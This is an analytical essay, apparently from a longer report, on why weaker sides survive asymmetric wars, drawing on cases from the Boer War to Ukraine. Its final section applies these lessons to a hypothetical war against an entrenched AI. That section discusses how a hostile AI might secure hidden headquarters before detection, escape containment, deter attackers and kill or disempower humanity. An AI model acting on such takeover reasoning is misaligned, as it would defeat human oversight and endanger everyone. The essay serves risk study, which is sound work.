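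The loss of the farms probably hurt the commandos more than the camps did, because men whose families were in the camps did not have to feed or protect them. At the end of 1901, after a public outcry in Britain, the army stopped bringing in families and left them to fend for themselves. According to NZHistory's *South African concentration camp*, the army meant this to burden the commandos. The change suggests that the British had come to doubt the camps' military value.

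The war also split the Boers. By May 1902, about a fifth of the Afrikaners still under arms were fighting on the British side, according to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*. The remaining commandos surrendered at the end of that month and gave up their independence. In return, Britain promised them eventual self-government and granted it within five years. Britain wanted a loyal and productive colony, which required Boer cooperation.

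### German South West Africa, 1904–08

The Herero, cattle herders in what is now central Namibia, rose against German rule in January 1904 and killed more than a hundred settlers and soldiers. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, wanted to defeat them and then negotiate. He argued against destroying them because the colony's economy needed them as cattle breeders and labourers. Berlin gave the command to General Lothar von Trotha, who had no interest in negotiating.

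On 11 August von Trotha attacked the Herero at the Waterberg plateau, where they had gathered with their families and herds. Most of them escaped east into the Omaheke desert. German troops followed, occupied the waterholes and kept the Herero from returning. On 2 October von Trotha announced that his soldiers would shoot every Herero man in German territory, armed or not, and would drive out the women and children or fire on them.

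The German government cancelled the order in December, partly because it was damaging Germany's reputation. By then thousands had died of thirst. The army put the survivors in forced-labor camps, where nearly half of the prisoners died. Estimates of the prewar Herero population range widely, but many historians put it at around 80,000. A count in 1911 found about 15,000.

The Nama, who lived further south, rose in October 1904. Some of them had served with the Germans against the Herero and knew how von Trotha fought. Small mounted bands, with perhaps 2,000 fighters in all, kept many thousands of German troops busy, and the last of them held out until 1907 or 1908. About half of the 20,000 Nama died.

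The German army beat the Herero at the Waterberg before von Trotha issued his extermination order, so the order did not win that war. It may have lengthened the war against the Nama, who had good reason to fear surrender. But von Trotha's methods left the Herero with no people or herds that could have supported another rising.

### Why guerrillas depend on their enemy's restraint

Guerrillas avoid battles they would lose, so they leave their farms and families undefended and have to hope that the enemy will not destroy them. Arreguín-Toft therefore argues that guerrilla war works only against an attacker who observes some moral limits.

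Arreguín-Toft says guerrillas need a sanctuary, such as a forest or a friendly country across the border, and a population that gives them food, information and recruits. An attacker can destroy either or both through what he calls *barbarism*, the systematic violation of the laws of war. The guerrillas then lose the means to fight, and they may also have nobody left to fight for.

The South African War is a clearer example of barbarism defeating a weaker belligerent than the Murid War, Arreguín-Toft's main example, because Britain's attack on the farms clearly came before the commandos gave up. The felling of the Chechen forest in the Murid War does fit his definition of barbarism, which includes deliberate destruction of a defender's natural environment. But a footnote in his article lists that war among those that ended through conciliation, by which he means bribes, amnesties and reforms.

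Attackers may hold back for moral and political reasons, as when British voters objected to the camps. They may also need the population as workers, taxpayers or future allies, which was Leutwein's argument for sparing the Herero. That need can protect civilians even from a government with no scruples, but not from one that wants only their land, or from an AI that can run its economy without them.

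### Where brutality failed

Many scholars of guerrilla war think that counter-insurgents' attacks on civilians usually help the guerrillas. Plakoudas (2015), in *Mass Killings of Civilians in Counter-Insurgency*, explains the reasoning. Guerrillas normally struggle to find recruits because a villager who joins them risks death, and if they win, he will enjoy most of the benefits whether he joined or not. Indiscriminate killing makes recruitment easier because staying at home is no longer safe. In occupied Greece, German, Italian and Bulgarian troops punished opponents of the resistance as well as its supporters, so cooperating with them gave people little protection. Soviet partisans sometimes provoked German reprisals to turn reluctant villagers against the occupiers.

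Russia had also made the mistake of relying on terror in the Caucasus before the Murid War. General Yermolov, who commanded there until 1827, wanted fear of his name to protect the frontier. Gammer thinks his campaigns increased hatred of Russia and strengthened the religious brotherhood that later led the resistance.

Mass reprisals worked in Serbia but failed in other parts of Yugoslavia. Germany conquered the country in less than two weeks in April 1941, and a revolt broke out in Serbia that summer. The German command ordered its troops to shoot 100 hostages for every German soldier killed. At Kragujevac in October, they shot more than 2,000 people, including schoolboys. Fear of further reprisals helped persuade the Chetniks, the royalist resistance, to stop most of their attacks on the Germans. The communist Partisans lost western Serbia and retreated towards Bosnia.

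In Bosnia and Croatia the Ustasha, a fascist movement that governed with German support, massacred Serbs. Many survivors joined the Partisans, who had several hundred thousand fighters by late 1944. The Partisans captured Italian weapons in 1943 and received more from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. The Red Army helped them take Belgrade. Germany needed most of its best divisions on other fronts throughout, so the Yugoslav case can't show what the same methods would have achieved with Germany's full strength behind them.

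The Soviet Union was not fighting another major war when it occupied Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989. Its forces bombed villages and destroyed crops and irrigation in areas that supported the mujahideen rebels. Estimates of Afghan deaths run to a million or more. About five million people, roughly a third of the population, fled the country, mostly to Pakistan and Iran. Soviet forces emptied much of the countryside that had fed the rebels, but the rebels kept fighting.

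They could do so because their support had moved across the border. Refugee camps in Pakistan supplied recruits, and the United States, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and China supplied weapons. Moscow would not invade Pakistan to cut off this support. In *Recapturing the Essentials of Counterinsurgency*, Joes considers such help so important that a government that cannot cut it off may do better not to start the war.

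Marshall thinks the lack of a reliable Afghan partner did the most harm. The government in Kabul was corrupt and divided, and many of its soldiers deserted. These explanations overlap, because even a competent government would have struggled to control a country whose rebels could retreat to safety and return with new weapons.

### What separates the two outcomes

Downes (2007), in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, used the South African War to study when indiscriminate violence can defeat guerrillas. Plakoudas reports Downes's four conditions and his warning that all of them must hold:

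- the population that the attacker targets is small
- the fighting takes place in a small area
- the guerrillas have no help from abroad
- the local population is firmly committed to the guerrillas

The last condition matters because if nearly everyone already supports the guerrillas, there are few neutral people left for brutality to antagonise, and milder methods have little chance of winning anyone over.

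Plakoudas thinks Sri Lanka's defeat of the Tamil Tigers in 2009 fits all four conditions. The Tigers drew their support from a minority in the north and east of an island, and the sea separated them from sympathisers in India. He also cites Italy's war in Libya. Between 1928 and 1932 the Italians moved more than half the nomads of Cyrenaica, in the east, into camps, where 40% died within three years. The rebels lost the support they needed to continue.

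The condition about area fits the four defeats less well. South West Africa is larger than Afghanistan, and the Boer republics together were larger than Britain. The attacker's ability to control the few things people need to live or move around seems to matter more. German troops could occupy desert waterholes, and the British could burn farms and run barbed wire across open grassland. The Soviet army had no comparable means of control in Afghanistan, which is mountainous and shares a border of more than 2,000 kilometres with Pakistan.

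Outside supply is the clearest difference between the successes and the failures. Shamil, the Herero and the Boer commandos received little or none in the decisive years, while the Yugoslav Partisans and the Afghan mujahideen received a great deal. But an attacker's brutality can bring the weaker side outside help. When the Ottoman Empire crushed a Bulgarian revolt in 1876, its massacres shocked Europe. Russia declared war the next year, and the Ottomans had to recognise an autonomous Bulgarian state. An attacker can ignore this risk only if nobody is both willing and able to intervene.

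Whether mass violence works also depends on what the attacker wants afterwards. Plakoudas cites a RAND study of 30 insurgencies between 1978 and 2008, which found that mass violence tends to work in the short run and do harm in the long run. Arreguín-Toft concludes that barbarism "sacrifices victory in peace for victory in war". France used torture to defeat Algerian insurgents in the city of Algiers in 1957, but left Algeria five years later.

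That lesson may come partly from the choice of cases, since the RAND study includes no nineteenth-century colonial conquests. In *Civilized Barbarism*, MacDonald assembled data on 193 colonial wars between 1816 and 2003, and argues that leaving such wars out has distorted the study of violence against civilians. Colonial powers sometimes wanted land without the people on it, and then they had much less to lose if those people hated them.

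Russia's two wars in the Caucasus allow a rough comparison. In the east, most of the population stayed after Shamil's surrender, and Chechens and Daghestanis rebelled again in 1877. In the west, Russia made the Circassians choose in the early 1860s between resettlement in the lowlands and exile in the Ottoman Empire. Hundreds of thousands left, and many died on the way. Gammer calls this a departure from Russia's usual wish to control people as well as territory. Russians, Armenians and Greeks settled the land they left, and he writes that the west has been quiet ever since.

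## What the cases have in common, and the competing explanations

The four defeated belligerents had some of the same advantages as the five survivors. The table rates how much each of the five offsetting factors helped the weaker side. The aims column records what the stronger side wanted and what it held back.

| Weaker side | Terrain | Outside supply | Stronger side's aims | Skill | Chokepoint | Result |
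|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1939–40 | strong in the forests | little | shrank during the war | high | none | survived |
| North Vietnam, 1965–75 | strong | a great deal | limited, no invasion of the North | mixed | none | won |
| Israel, 1967 and 1973 | some, on the Golan | some | limited in 1973 | high | none | won |
| Ukraine since 2022 | some | a great deal | wide, but with partial effort | high | weak | surviving so far |
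| Iran, 2026 | some | little | no invasion | mixed | strong | surviving so far |
| Japan, 1941–45 | some, from distance | none | unconditional surrender | high at first | none | defeated |
| Murids, 1830–59 | strong until the Russians felled the forest | little | conquest | high | none | defeated |
| Boers, 1899–1902 | some | little | annexation | high | none | defeated |
| Herero and Nama, 1904–08 | some | little | destruction, from October 1904 | mixed | none | defeated |

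Several entries are open to dispute:

- **Finland, aims.** Stalin probably set out to control the whole country, and gave that up within two months.
- **North Vietnam, skill.** Its army was very good at moving and hiding supplies but lost most of its large battles against American troops.
- **Israel, supply.** It fought mainly with weapons it had bought beforehand, and most of the American airlift of 1973 arrived after the ceasefire.
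- **Israel, aims.** The entry describes Egypt in 1973. Israel's victory in 1967 came too quickly to show what the Arab governments would have settled for.
- **Ukraine, chokepoint.** Strikes on refineries have left Russian motorists short of petrol, but the army still has diesel.
- **Japan, aims.** The United States gave priority to Germany, but it would not negotiate over Japan's surrender.

Outside supply and their enemies' limited aims distinguish the survivors from the defeated better than skill or terrain does. Apart from Israel in 1967, every survivor had either plentiful supply from abroad or an enemy that was prepared to stop short of conquest, and North Vietnam had both. None of the defeated had either advantage, though Japan, the Murids and the Boers all fought well, and the Chechen forest protected its defenders for years.

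That result is weaker than it looks. A rule with two factors can fit nine cases by chance, especially when the person rating them knows how each war ended. Hindsight affects the rating of aims most, because the best evidence that a government had limited aims is often that it stopped. If Stalin had marched on to Helsinki in March 1940, a rater would have recorded his aim in Finland as conquest. Political scientists have tried to explain why weaker sides win or survive with theories that cover many more wars.

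### The side with less at stake

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, started from the fact that Algerian and Vietnamese insurgents could not invade France or the United States. The stronger side was therefore fighting a limited war, while the weaker side, which faced occupation, was fighting a total one. Fighting comes before everything else in a total war, but in a limited war it competes with welfare spending and low taxes, and voters or rival politicians become less patient as the war goes on.

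In this theory, dead soldiers and wrecked equipment matter only once they cause political trouble at home. The battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved just 3% of the French forces in Indochina, but losing it left the French government unable to send more troops. Guerrillas can also force the stronger side to choose between spreading its troops out to hold territory, which makes them easy to attack, and concentrating them, which leaves other areas unguarded. Sending enough troops to do both increases the war's burden at home.

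Mack thought dictatorships were less exposed to this pressure but not immune. His example was Portugal, where the government tolerated no public opposition to its wars in Africa but the ruling elite disagreed about them. In spring 1974, after he had finished the article but before it came out, a coup overthrew that government, and Portugal soon gave up its African colonies.

North Vietnam and Iran fit Mack's theory well. Finland fits only in part. Stalin had more important concerns elsewhere, but no opposition in Moscow forced him to settle. Putin's reluctance to conscript Russians is the kind of restraint Mack would expect, but after almost five years Putin has not reduced his demands. The Boer War counts against the theory. Mack names it as one of the few colonial wars that met real opposition at home, yet Britain fought on until it won.

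He also allowed for exceptions. White settlers in Rhodesia and South Africa, and the Israelis, believed their survival was at stake, so they would fight much harder than a distant imperial power. The Soviet Union crushed Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 partly because it saw both countries as vital to its security. These exceptions are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to test, because it is hard to measure how much a government cares about a war before it gives up or wins.

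Arreguín-Toft objects that a powerful state may care a great deal about a small war. Britain fought the Boers because it believed its hold on India depended on the sea route around the Cape. American leaders came to see South Vietnam as a test of their country's credibility. He adds that a difference in stakes can't explain why some of these wars end in weeks and others last for decades.

### Matching and mismatched strategies

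Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is that the weaker side tends to win when the two sides fight in different ways. A *direct* strategy aims at the enemy's armed forces, and an *indirect* one at its will to fight. He gives each side one strategy of each kind, which makes four combinations:

| | Weaker side defends with its army | Weaker side wages guerrilla war |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger side attacks the enemy's forces** | Same approach: stronger side should win quickly | Opposite approaches: weaker side should win |
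| **Stronger side attacks civilians (barbarism)** | Opposite approaches: weaker side should win | Same approach: stronger side should win |

When the approaches match, nothing offsets the stronger side's advantage in resources. When they differ, the war lasts longer than the stronger side's public expected, which gives the political pressure Mack described time to build. The data are consistent with this explanation. Stronger sides won 76% of the wars with the same approach, while weaker sides won 63% of those with opposite approaches. The wars with opposite approaches lasted 4.86 years on average, compared with 2.69 years for the others.

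In 29 wars the strategies changed over time, and Arreguín-Toft counted only the last combination. The South African War counts as same-approach because it ended with Boer guerrillas fighting a British army that burned farms and put civilians in camps. Nobody could have known in 1899 which strategies the war would end with, so the theory is better at explaining a war afterwards than at forecasting it.

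Vietnam was harder to classify because it had several combinations at once. In Arreguín-Toft's account, the United States lost two contests, the bombing of the North and the early war against the guerrillas. It won the large battles against regular units and the later guerrilla war, the latter through the Phoenix programme, which targeted Viet Cong leaders. He judges that the failed attempt to beat guerrillas with conventional attacks decided the outcome, and he describes the war as opposite-approach, but the list at the end of his article codes it as same-approach. Recoding one war hardly changes the percentages, but Vietnam is the article's only detailed case study.

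The list also shows that the theory predicts outcomes only slightly better than always picking the stronger side, which would be right about 71% of the time. The two sides used opposite approaches in only 22 of about 170 classified wars, and the stronger side won eight of those. Picking the weaker side in those 22 wars would add a net six correct predictions, raising the figure to about 74%. Around seven in ten of the stronger sides' failures came in same-approach wars, where the theory predicts that the stronger side will win.

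The theory also cannot explain most of the rise in weaker-side victories since 1800, though explaining that rise was one of its main purposes. Wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches grew from 5.9% of the total in 1800–49 to 22.2% in 1950–98. If weaker sides had won 24% of same-approach wars and 63% of opposite-approach wars throughout, that change would have raised their overall success rate by about six percentage points, but the actual rise was about 39 points.

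Among the nine cases, Japan, the Murids and the Boers lost, as Arreguín-Toft's theory predicts. Iran also fits, since American aircraft mostly attacked its forces while it attacked shipping to make the war more expensive. Israel in 1967 and Ukraine do not fit, because they mainly fought army against army and did well. Arreguín-Toft codes the war in South West Africa as opposite-approach, which should have favored the weaker side, but Germany won.

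Souva (2007), reviewing Arreguín-Toft's later book *How the Weak Win Wars*, complains that it never reports how often guerrilla war fails. The book's coding hides the answer because it puts guerrillas whom the stronger side beat through barbarism in the same-approach group, along with conventional armies that lost on the battlefield. A weaker side deciding whether to fight a guerrilla war would want the two counted separately.

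Other collections of wars give a rough idea of how often the weaker side wins. *External Support to Insurgencies* (Reider, 2014) cites a RAND study by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki in which insurgents won 26 of 74 clearly decided wars, or 35%, but many of them were fighting their own governments rather than a foreign power. *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, by Enterline and Magagnoli, examines 66 wars between foreign powers and insurgents but counts only military success. By that standard, France won in Algeria even though it left the country in 1962.

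Souva also points out that geography, technology and the type of government affect which strategy a belligerent chooses. A movement with thick forest and a friendly country next door is more likely to wage guerrilla war, so success attributed to the strategy may be due to the forest or the neighbour.

Arreguín-Toft tried to isolate the effect of strategy with an American football video game. He recalled in a comment on Richardson's *Book Review* (2011) that he ran sets of 100 plays, changing only the combination of attack and defence, and that the combination made a significant difference. His advisers and editors persuaded him to leave the experiment out of his book. Football teams field equal numbers, so the experiment could not show whether a good combination makes up for being outnumbered.

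### Help from outside

Jeffrey Record, who taught strategy at the US Air War College, thought that both theories neglected foreign help. In *The American Way of War*, he calls it the factor that successful insurgencies most often share and says that "few if any" have won without it. He reaches the same conclusion in *Beating Goliath* (2007) from eleven wars since 1775. He does not claim that help guarantees success.

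Record chose his wars largely because the weaker side won, so his sample has the selection problem Geddes described. The RAND figures are better evidence because they include insurgents who lost. Insurgents with a safe base area won 23 of 52 decided wars (44%), and those without one won 3 of 22 (14%). Insurgents with a state sponsor won about twice as often as they lost, while those whose sponsor abandoned them lost four times as often as they won.

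Reider also cites a study by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson of 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, which found that substantial outside support cut a government's likelihood of victory by 87%. Lyall and Wilson found no evidence that rough terrain helped insurgents win.

The Dupuy Institute's *Third-Party Insurgencies* (2016), by contrast, reports that the level of outside support was not a primary driver of insurgent success in its 89 cases. Some of the disagreement may come from how outside support is defined. The term covers both a safe base across the border and a large delivery of rifles, but a movement can survive much longer without the rifles than without the base. RAND's *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (2001) lists safe havens among the most useful kinds of support, along with money, political backing and direct military assistance.

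Outsiders may also pick movements that already have a chance. Reider cites research by Idean Salehyan and two colleagues showing that support goes mostly to moderately strong rebels and less often to the very weak or very strong. Some of the insurgents who lost without help would therefore have lost even if they had received it.

Cases in which the help suddenly stopped avoid part of this problem. Yugoslavia closed its border to the Greek communists in 1949, and the Greek government defeated them soon afterwards, though the border was not the only reason. In Algeria, the French built an electrified fence with mines and sensors along the Tunisian and Moroccan borders, which reduced infiltration by as much as 90% and contributed to their military victory. France still gave up Algeria four years after finishing the fence. Outside supply kept the Algerians fighting, but politics in France decided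 the war, much as Mack would expect.

Arreguín-Toft checked whether foreign help could explain his result. Among weaker sides that received none, those in opposite-approach wars were still three times as likely to win as those in same-approach wars, which shows that strategy matters even without foreign help. This doesn't contradict Record, because it doesn't show how often unaided belligerents win overall. China's communists and Fidel Castro's rebels in Cuba are the usual examples of victory without a safe base abroad. Both beat their own country's government, and Castro's opponent was notoriously corrupt.

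The need for supply from abroad also seems to depend on the length of the war. Finland fought for 105 days, partly on stocks that were nearly gone by the end, and Iran had built up its own missiles and drones beforehand. North Vietnam fought for ten years and Ukraine has fought for almost five, and neither could have replaced what it used without outside help.

Record also believes that insurgents do better against democracies than against strong dictatorships. The nine cases offer little support for this. The United States and Britain won two of the four wars that the weaker side lost, while Stalin stopped short of conquering Finland and Putin has so far failed to conquer Ukraine.

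### Skill, and where it comes from

Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) argues that how an army uses its forces usually matters more in battle than their number. Since the First World War, firepower has been so deadly that troops in the open do not last long. A skilled army spreads out, uses cover, and moves in small groups while other troops fire to keep the enemy's heads down. In defence, it keeps reserves behind a deep position so a single breakthrough does not end the battle.

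One of Biddle's examples is Operation Goodwood in July 1944. The British attacked near Caen, in Normandy, with three armoured divisions and enormous air support. They lost hundreds of tanks and advanced only about seven miles, because the German defence was deep and many British tanks attacked without enough infantry.

Numbers matter more once both sides fight well, since neither can easily destroy the other and the larger force can absorb more losses. Finland fits this closely. The Soviet lead in men and guns achieved little on the Karelian Isthmus while tanks and infantry attacked separately, but it broke the Finnish line once they attacked together. Ukraine also fits, since Russia wasted a 12-to-1 advantage north of Kyiv in 2022, but from that summer the war turned into a contest of shells, drones and recruits. However, Biddle's theory is about battles, so it can't explain why the United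 States left Vietnam after winning most of the large ones.

Beckley's *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010) compares losses in battle to explain why some armies are more skilled than others. Economically developed countries consistently did better than poor ones, and once Beckley took development into account, other popular explanations, such as democracy and Western culture, added little. A rich country has more people who can maintain complicated machines and run large organisations, and it can afford to train them.

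Israel fits Beckley's explanation most clearly, because it was much richer per head than Egypt. North Vietnam also fits if the measure is soldiers lost rather than who won. Ukraine is a problem for the explanation, because it was less than half as rich per head as Russia in 2022 and has lost far fewer soldiers. Western training, intelligence and money account for part of that difference in losses, as does Russia having done most of the attacking. Japan is also a problem, because it was much poorer than Britain when it took Singapore.

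If Beckley is broadly right, many states that looked materially weak but skilled had an economic advantage that a count of people and tanks leaves out. In that case, a poor belligerent could not acquire the same skill just by changing its tactics.

### How well resources predict the winner

*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel, 2019) tested the standard measure of relative power, a ratio that combines population, troops, military spending and industry. The ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes between states ended. A measure that used machine learning to combine the same data more flexibly predicted outcomes about ten times better than the ratio did.

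Resources therefore help predict who will prevail, but a single ratio discards much of the information they contain. Most of these disputes ended without much fighting, so they are weaker evidence about long wars. For very unequal wars, the stronger side's 71.5% win rate is still a better starting point, and none of the theories improves on it by much.

One reason may be that these studies usually ask who won. A weaker side often needs only to keep the stronger one from winning.

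### Avoiding defeat and winning

Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's 1969 remark that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose," but qualifies it. He argues that insurgents need only keep enough of their force out of reach to avoid defeat, but that to win they must also inflict losses on the stronger side year after year, and that side's public must be able to see that they are still undefeated.

Avoiding defeat takes much less strength than winning by attack. Under the old 3-to-1 rule, 100 units in good positions can hold off 300, but if those 300 dig in, the weaker side needs 900 to drive them out. The rule is crude, but the gap it describes appeared in both Ukraine and Vietnam. Ukraine stopped a larger army in 2022 but failed to break through Russian minefields in 2023. North Vietnam kept the United States from winning for eight years but lost heavily when it attacked with a conventional army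 in 1972. It conquered the South only after American aircraft had stopped defending the country.

Most of the survivors had a modest military task. Finland had to hold out until Stalin preferred a treaty, and Iran's government has had to stay in power under bombing. Ukraine has met the minimum by surviving, but it also wants its territory back, which survival alone won't achieve.

Israel in 1967 is the clearest exception. It could not keep its army mobilized for long, so waiting would have hurt it more than its opponents, and it had to win quickly. It did so through a rare combination of superior skill, surprise and an enemy that had left its aircraft exposed.

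Japan, Shamil and the Boers also tried to hold out, but delay gave the Americans time to build ships, the Russians time to fell trees and the British time to build blockhouses. Holding out works only when delay hurts the stronger side more than the weaker one, or brings the weaker side new help.

### Why one advantage was rarely enough

Record came to think the rival theories were compatible. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Proverbial Contest* (2007), a review of his book, he concludes that victories by the weaker side are exceptional and almost always involve some combination of stronger will, better strategy and foreign help. The survivors in the table all relied on combinations too. Finnish skill worked best in the forest, and Ukraine's drone industry runs largely on foreign money. Iran's position on the strait would have been much less useful against an enemy willing to invade.

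A likely reason is that the factors solve different problems. Terrain and skill slow the rate at which the weaker side loses people and equipment, and outside supply replaces what it has lost, but neither makes a determined enemy withdraw. The stronger side withdraws only if it decides that it has better uses for its forces. That decision depends on its aims, and a chokepoint can speed it up. Shamil had excellent terrain and skilled fighters, but no foreign power replaced his losses and the tsar would not settle for less than conquest.

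The factors also affect one another, which a table with a separate column for each doesn't show. Finnish terrain and skill probably did much to limit Stalin's aims, and Chinese aid to North Vietnam both replaced losses and helped deter an American invasion.

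## Terrain, outside supply and chokepoints against an entrenched AI

Finland, Ukraine and Iran survived mainly by defending what they held. People trying to dislodge an entrenched AI would have to attack, because the AI would already hold the factories, power stations and weapons. People who only wanted to survive outside its control could still defend. A forest or foreign ally might be enough for survival but useless for dislodging the AI, so the two goals should be assessed separately.

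What follows about an AI's conduct in war is inference from older wars, from today's machines and from a few studies and exercises.

### The AI would be the defender

The old 3-to-1 rule says that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. By that rule, people who could only just hold off the AI's attacks would have a third of its strength, so they would need nine times their current strength to drive it out of its own positions.

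Drones seem to have made attacking even harder. *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) describes a band 10 to 20 miles wide on both sides of the front where most casualties occur. The front is more than 700 miles long and has barely moved in four years. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine increasingly uses machines to hold its side. An AI could presumably hold its own line without any soldiers.

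The kill zone would probably protect people less well than it would protect the AI. It stops Russian attacks largely because drones kill the soldiers who try to cross it, and Russia has trouble replacing them. An AI that attacked with machines would lose only equipment, and it could keep attacking as long as its factories could replace the losses.

Attackers can choose where to strike. An AI with mines, cables and power lines on several continents would have to defend everywhere, as South Vietnam did, though cheap machines could guard many of the sites. Raids might slow the AI down but would not take away its base.

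An attack would be most likely to succeed before the AI was entrenched. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that people could at first attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers stood. He therefore expects hostile AIs to look early for a protected "headquarters", perhaps underground or split across many sites. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. Egypt built aircraft shelters only after Israel had destroyed most of its aircraft, but an entrenched AI would probably have its shelters before the war began.

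### What terrain would still do

Terrain hid the weaker side's people, forced attackers onto a few routes, made it hard to supply their forces and physically wore down their soldiers. Machines change all four effects by different amounts.

Hiding has become much harder for large groups. On 13 November 2026, nine hours of fog over part of eastern Ukraine halved the number of Ukrainian drone flights. Russian armoured vehicles tried to use the fog as cover, but the Ukrainians spotted one column nine miles from the contested zone (Axe, 2026, *As Fog Settled On The East, Russia Attacked Three Ways*). There has also been less fog than Russian troops hoped for, and Axe thinks this and better drones could give them a very hard winter (2026, *Russian troops love fog*). A Ukrainian brigade told Vivdych that Russian troops keep trying to slip through in groups of two to four (2026, *Russia steps up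 fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes*).

The surveillance in Ukraine covers a strip 700 miles long and 20 to 40 miles wide, or 14,000 to 28,000 square miles. The world's land area is roughly two to four thousand times larger, and an AI would need an enormous number of drones to watch all of it as closely. It might eventually build them. Until then, a few people could probably stay hidden in remote country, but an army or a community with fields, vehicles and workshops could not. Hiding therefore helps people survive, but to attack the AI's base they would have to gather where it could see them.

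Rough terrain would restrict movement less than it used to. Snow and forest kept the Soviet 44th Division on the Raate road, but drones can fly over both. Ore, building materials and heavy machines would still have to move by road, rail and sea, so ambushes in rough terrain could delay the AI's construction. Near the AI's base, though, its human opponents would be the ones approaching along a few routes while it watched them.

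Distance probably keeps more of its value. Machines far from home need electricity and spare parts, much as Soviet troops needed field kitchens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how far today's robots are from independence, and Lee pictures a prototype that runs for an hour or two on its battery and breaks down after a few days. Better robots would go further, and an AI could build charging stations and workshops step by step into the wilderness, as Russia built forts in Chechnya. Distance could still give survivors years, but it wouldn't help them dislodge the AI, since they would be just as far from its base.

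Against an entrenched AI, only people would suffer the bodily harm that difficult terrain does to soldiers. Malaria reportedly killed many North Vietnamese soldiers on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, and groups hiding from an AI in jungle or mountains would face similar dangers without hospitals. Cold drains batteries and mud stops wheeled vehicles, but the AI could replace the machines it lost.

An AI could also change the terrain. Russia had to cut down the Chechen forest with axes, but an AI with a large industrial base would have much stronger tools.

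### Scattered survivors

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes a 2025 study he led on whether an AI could kill everyone. His team hypothesised that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to eliminate, then looked for ways to prove this wrong.

The team concluded that detonating all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would most likely leave some survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team found two plausible routes to extinction. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, although the AI would still have to find the communities that isolated themselves. Releasing a few hundred million tons of the most powerful greenhouse gases could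 make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

The study lists four things an AI would need in order to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that could cause it
- enough human help to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people

An entrenched AI would probably control those systems and no longer need people. It would also have less need to hide, since it could defend itself. Of the four obstacles, only the AI's aims would remain, along with the practical difficulty of reaching isolated groups. The study is therefore more reassuring about an AI still hiding among people than about one that has already taken over.

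The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that an AI does not need to kill everyone to take control. It gave the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or 0.01% of the Dutch population. The Dutch army had already been fighting for several days, so the share of deaths was a few times higher, but still tiny. A more serious weakness in the comparison is that most Dutch people expected to live through an occupation, whereas people who thought the AI meant to kill them would have less reason to surrender.

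The Dutch case is better evidence about dislodging an entrenched occupier. Nearly all of the population survived the surrender, and a resistance movement formed, but it took Allied armies to drive the Germans out, with weapons from factories Germany could not reach.

Scattered survivors would have no such factories. If 800,000 people remained and 9% of them served in uniform, the same share as in Finland, they would have 72,000 soldiers spread around the world. They could not soon rebuild a comparable industry. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster and Lee's opponent in the debate, guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people.

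*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction from two other permanent losses. In irreversible collapse, people survive but lose the means to restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people might even be prosperous, but they have permanently lost their influence over the future. Remote terrain offers some protection against extinction but very little against the other two.

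Protecting whole cities would leave people with more to rebuild from. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper's optimistic view that engineers can design safeguards to protect American infrastructure from attacks by a superintelligent AI. If such safeguards worked, organised societies might survive alongside a hostile AI, but they would still need some way to attack it if they wanted to remove it.

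### Who would supply the resistance?

North Vietnam and Ukraine fought on with weapons from countries their enemies would not attack. A resistance to an AI would also need a patron with its own industry, one that the AI could not or would not attack.

If the AI held only one country, many other states could support a resistance. They would still have factories and armies, some would have nuclear weapons, and most would have reason to fear the AI's next move. They could take in refugees, as Pakistan did for the Afghans, and they might gather enough strength to invade. But the AI could also deter them. Karnofsky thinks an AI headquarters could acquire enough destructive power that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The resistance might then have a safe patron and ample supplies but still be unable to remove the AI.

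If the AI held the whole world, its opponents would have no outside patron to supply them. They would have only what they had hidden beforehand and what they could steal.

An AI might also hold one territory while copies of it run on computers elsewhere. A patron's factories could then be out of range of its missiles but still open to cyberattack. Ukraine's trouble with Starlink in October 2026 suggests how much an army with foreign support can depend on a network it does not control.

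Rival states might not all help the resistance. The Soviet Union and China each gave North Vietnam more because they were competing, but states could also compete for an AI's favour. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a fictional scenario in which two AI systems declare themselves the world's government. A minority of people, though more than a few per cent, side with the AIs and win the war that follows with their help. The scenario is not evidence that this would happen, but many Boers were fighting for Britain by the end of the South African War, so it would be unwise to assume that everyone would stay on the human side.

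Other AI systems might also help people. Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power among AIs would protect people, because AIs whose goals all differed from ours might coordinate against us. That depends on whether they would gain more from cooperating than from fighting one another. Misaligned AIs with conflicting goals might instead arm people to weaken a rival. Such help could stop at any time, as Yugoslavia's help to the Greek communists did, and a victory might just replace one AI ruler with another.

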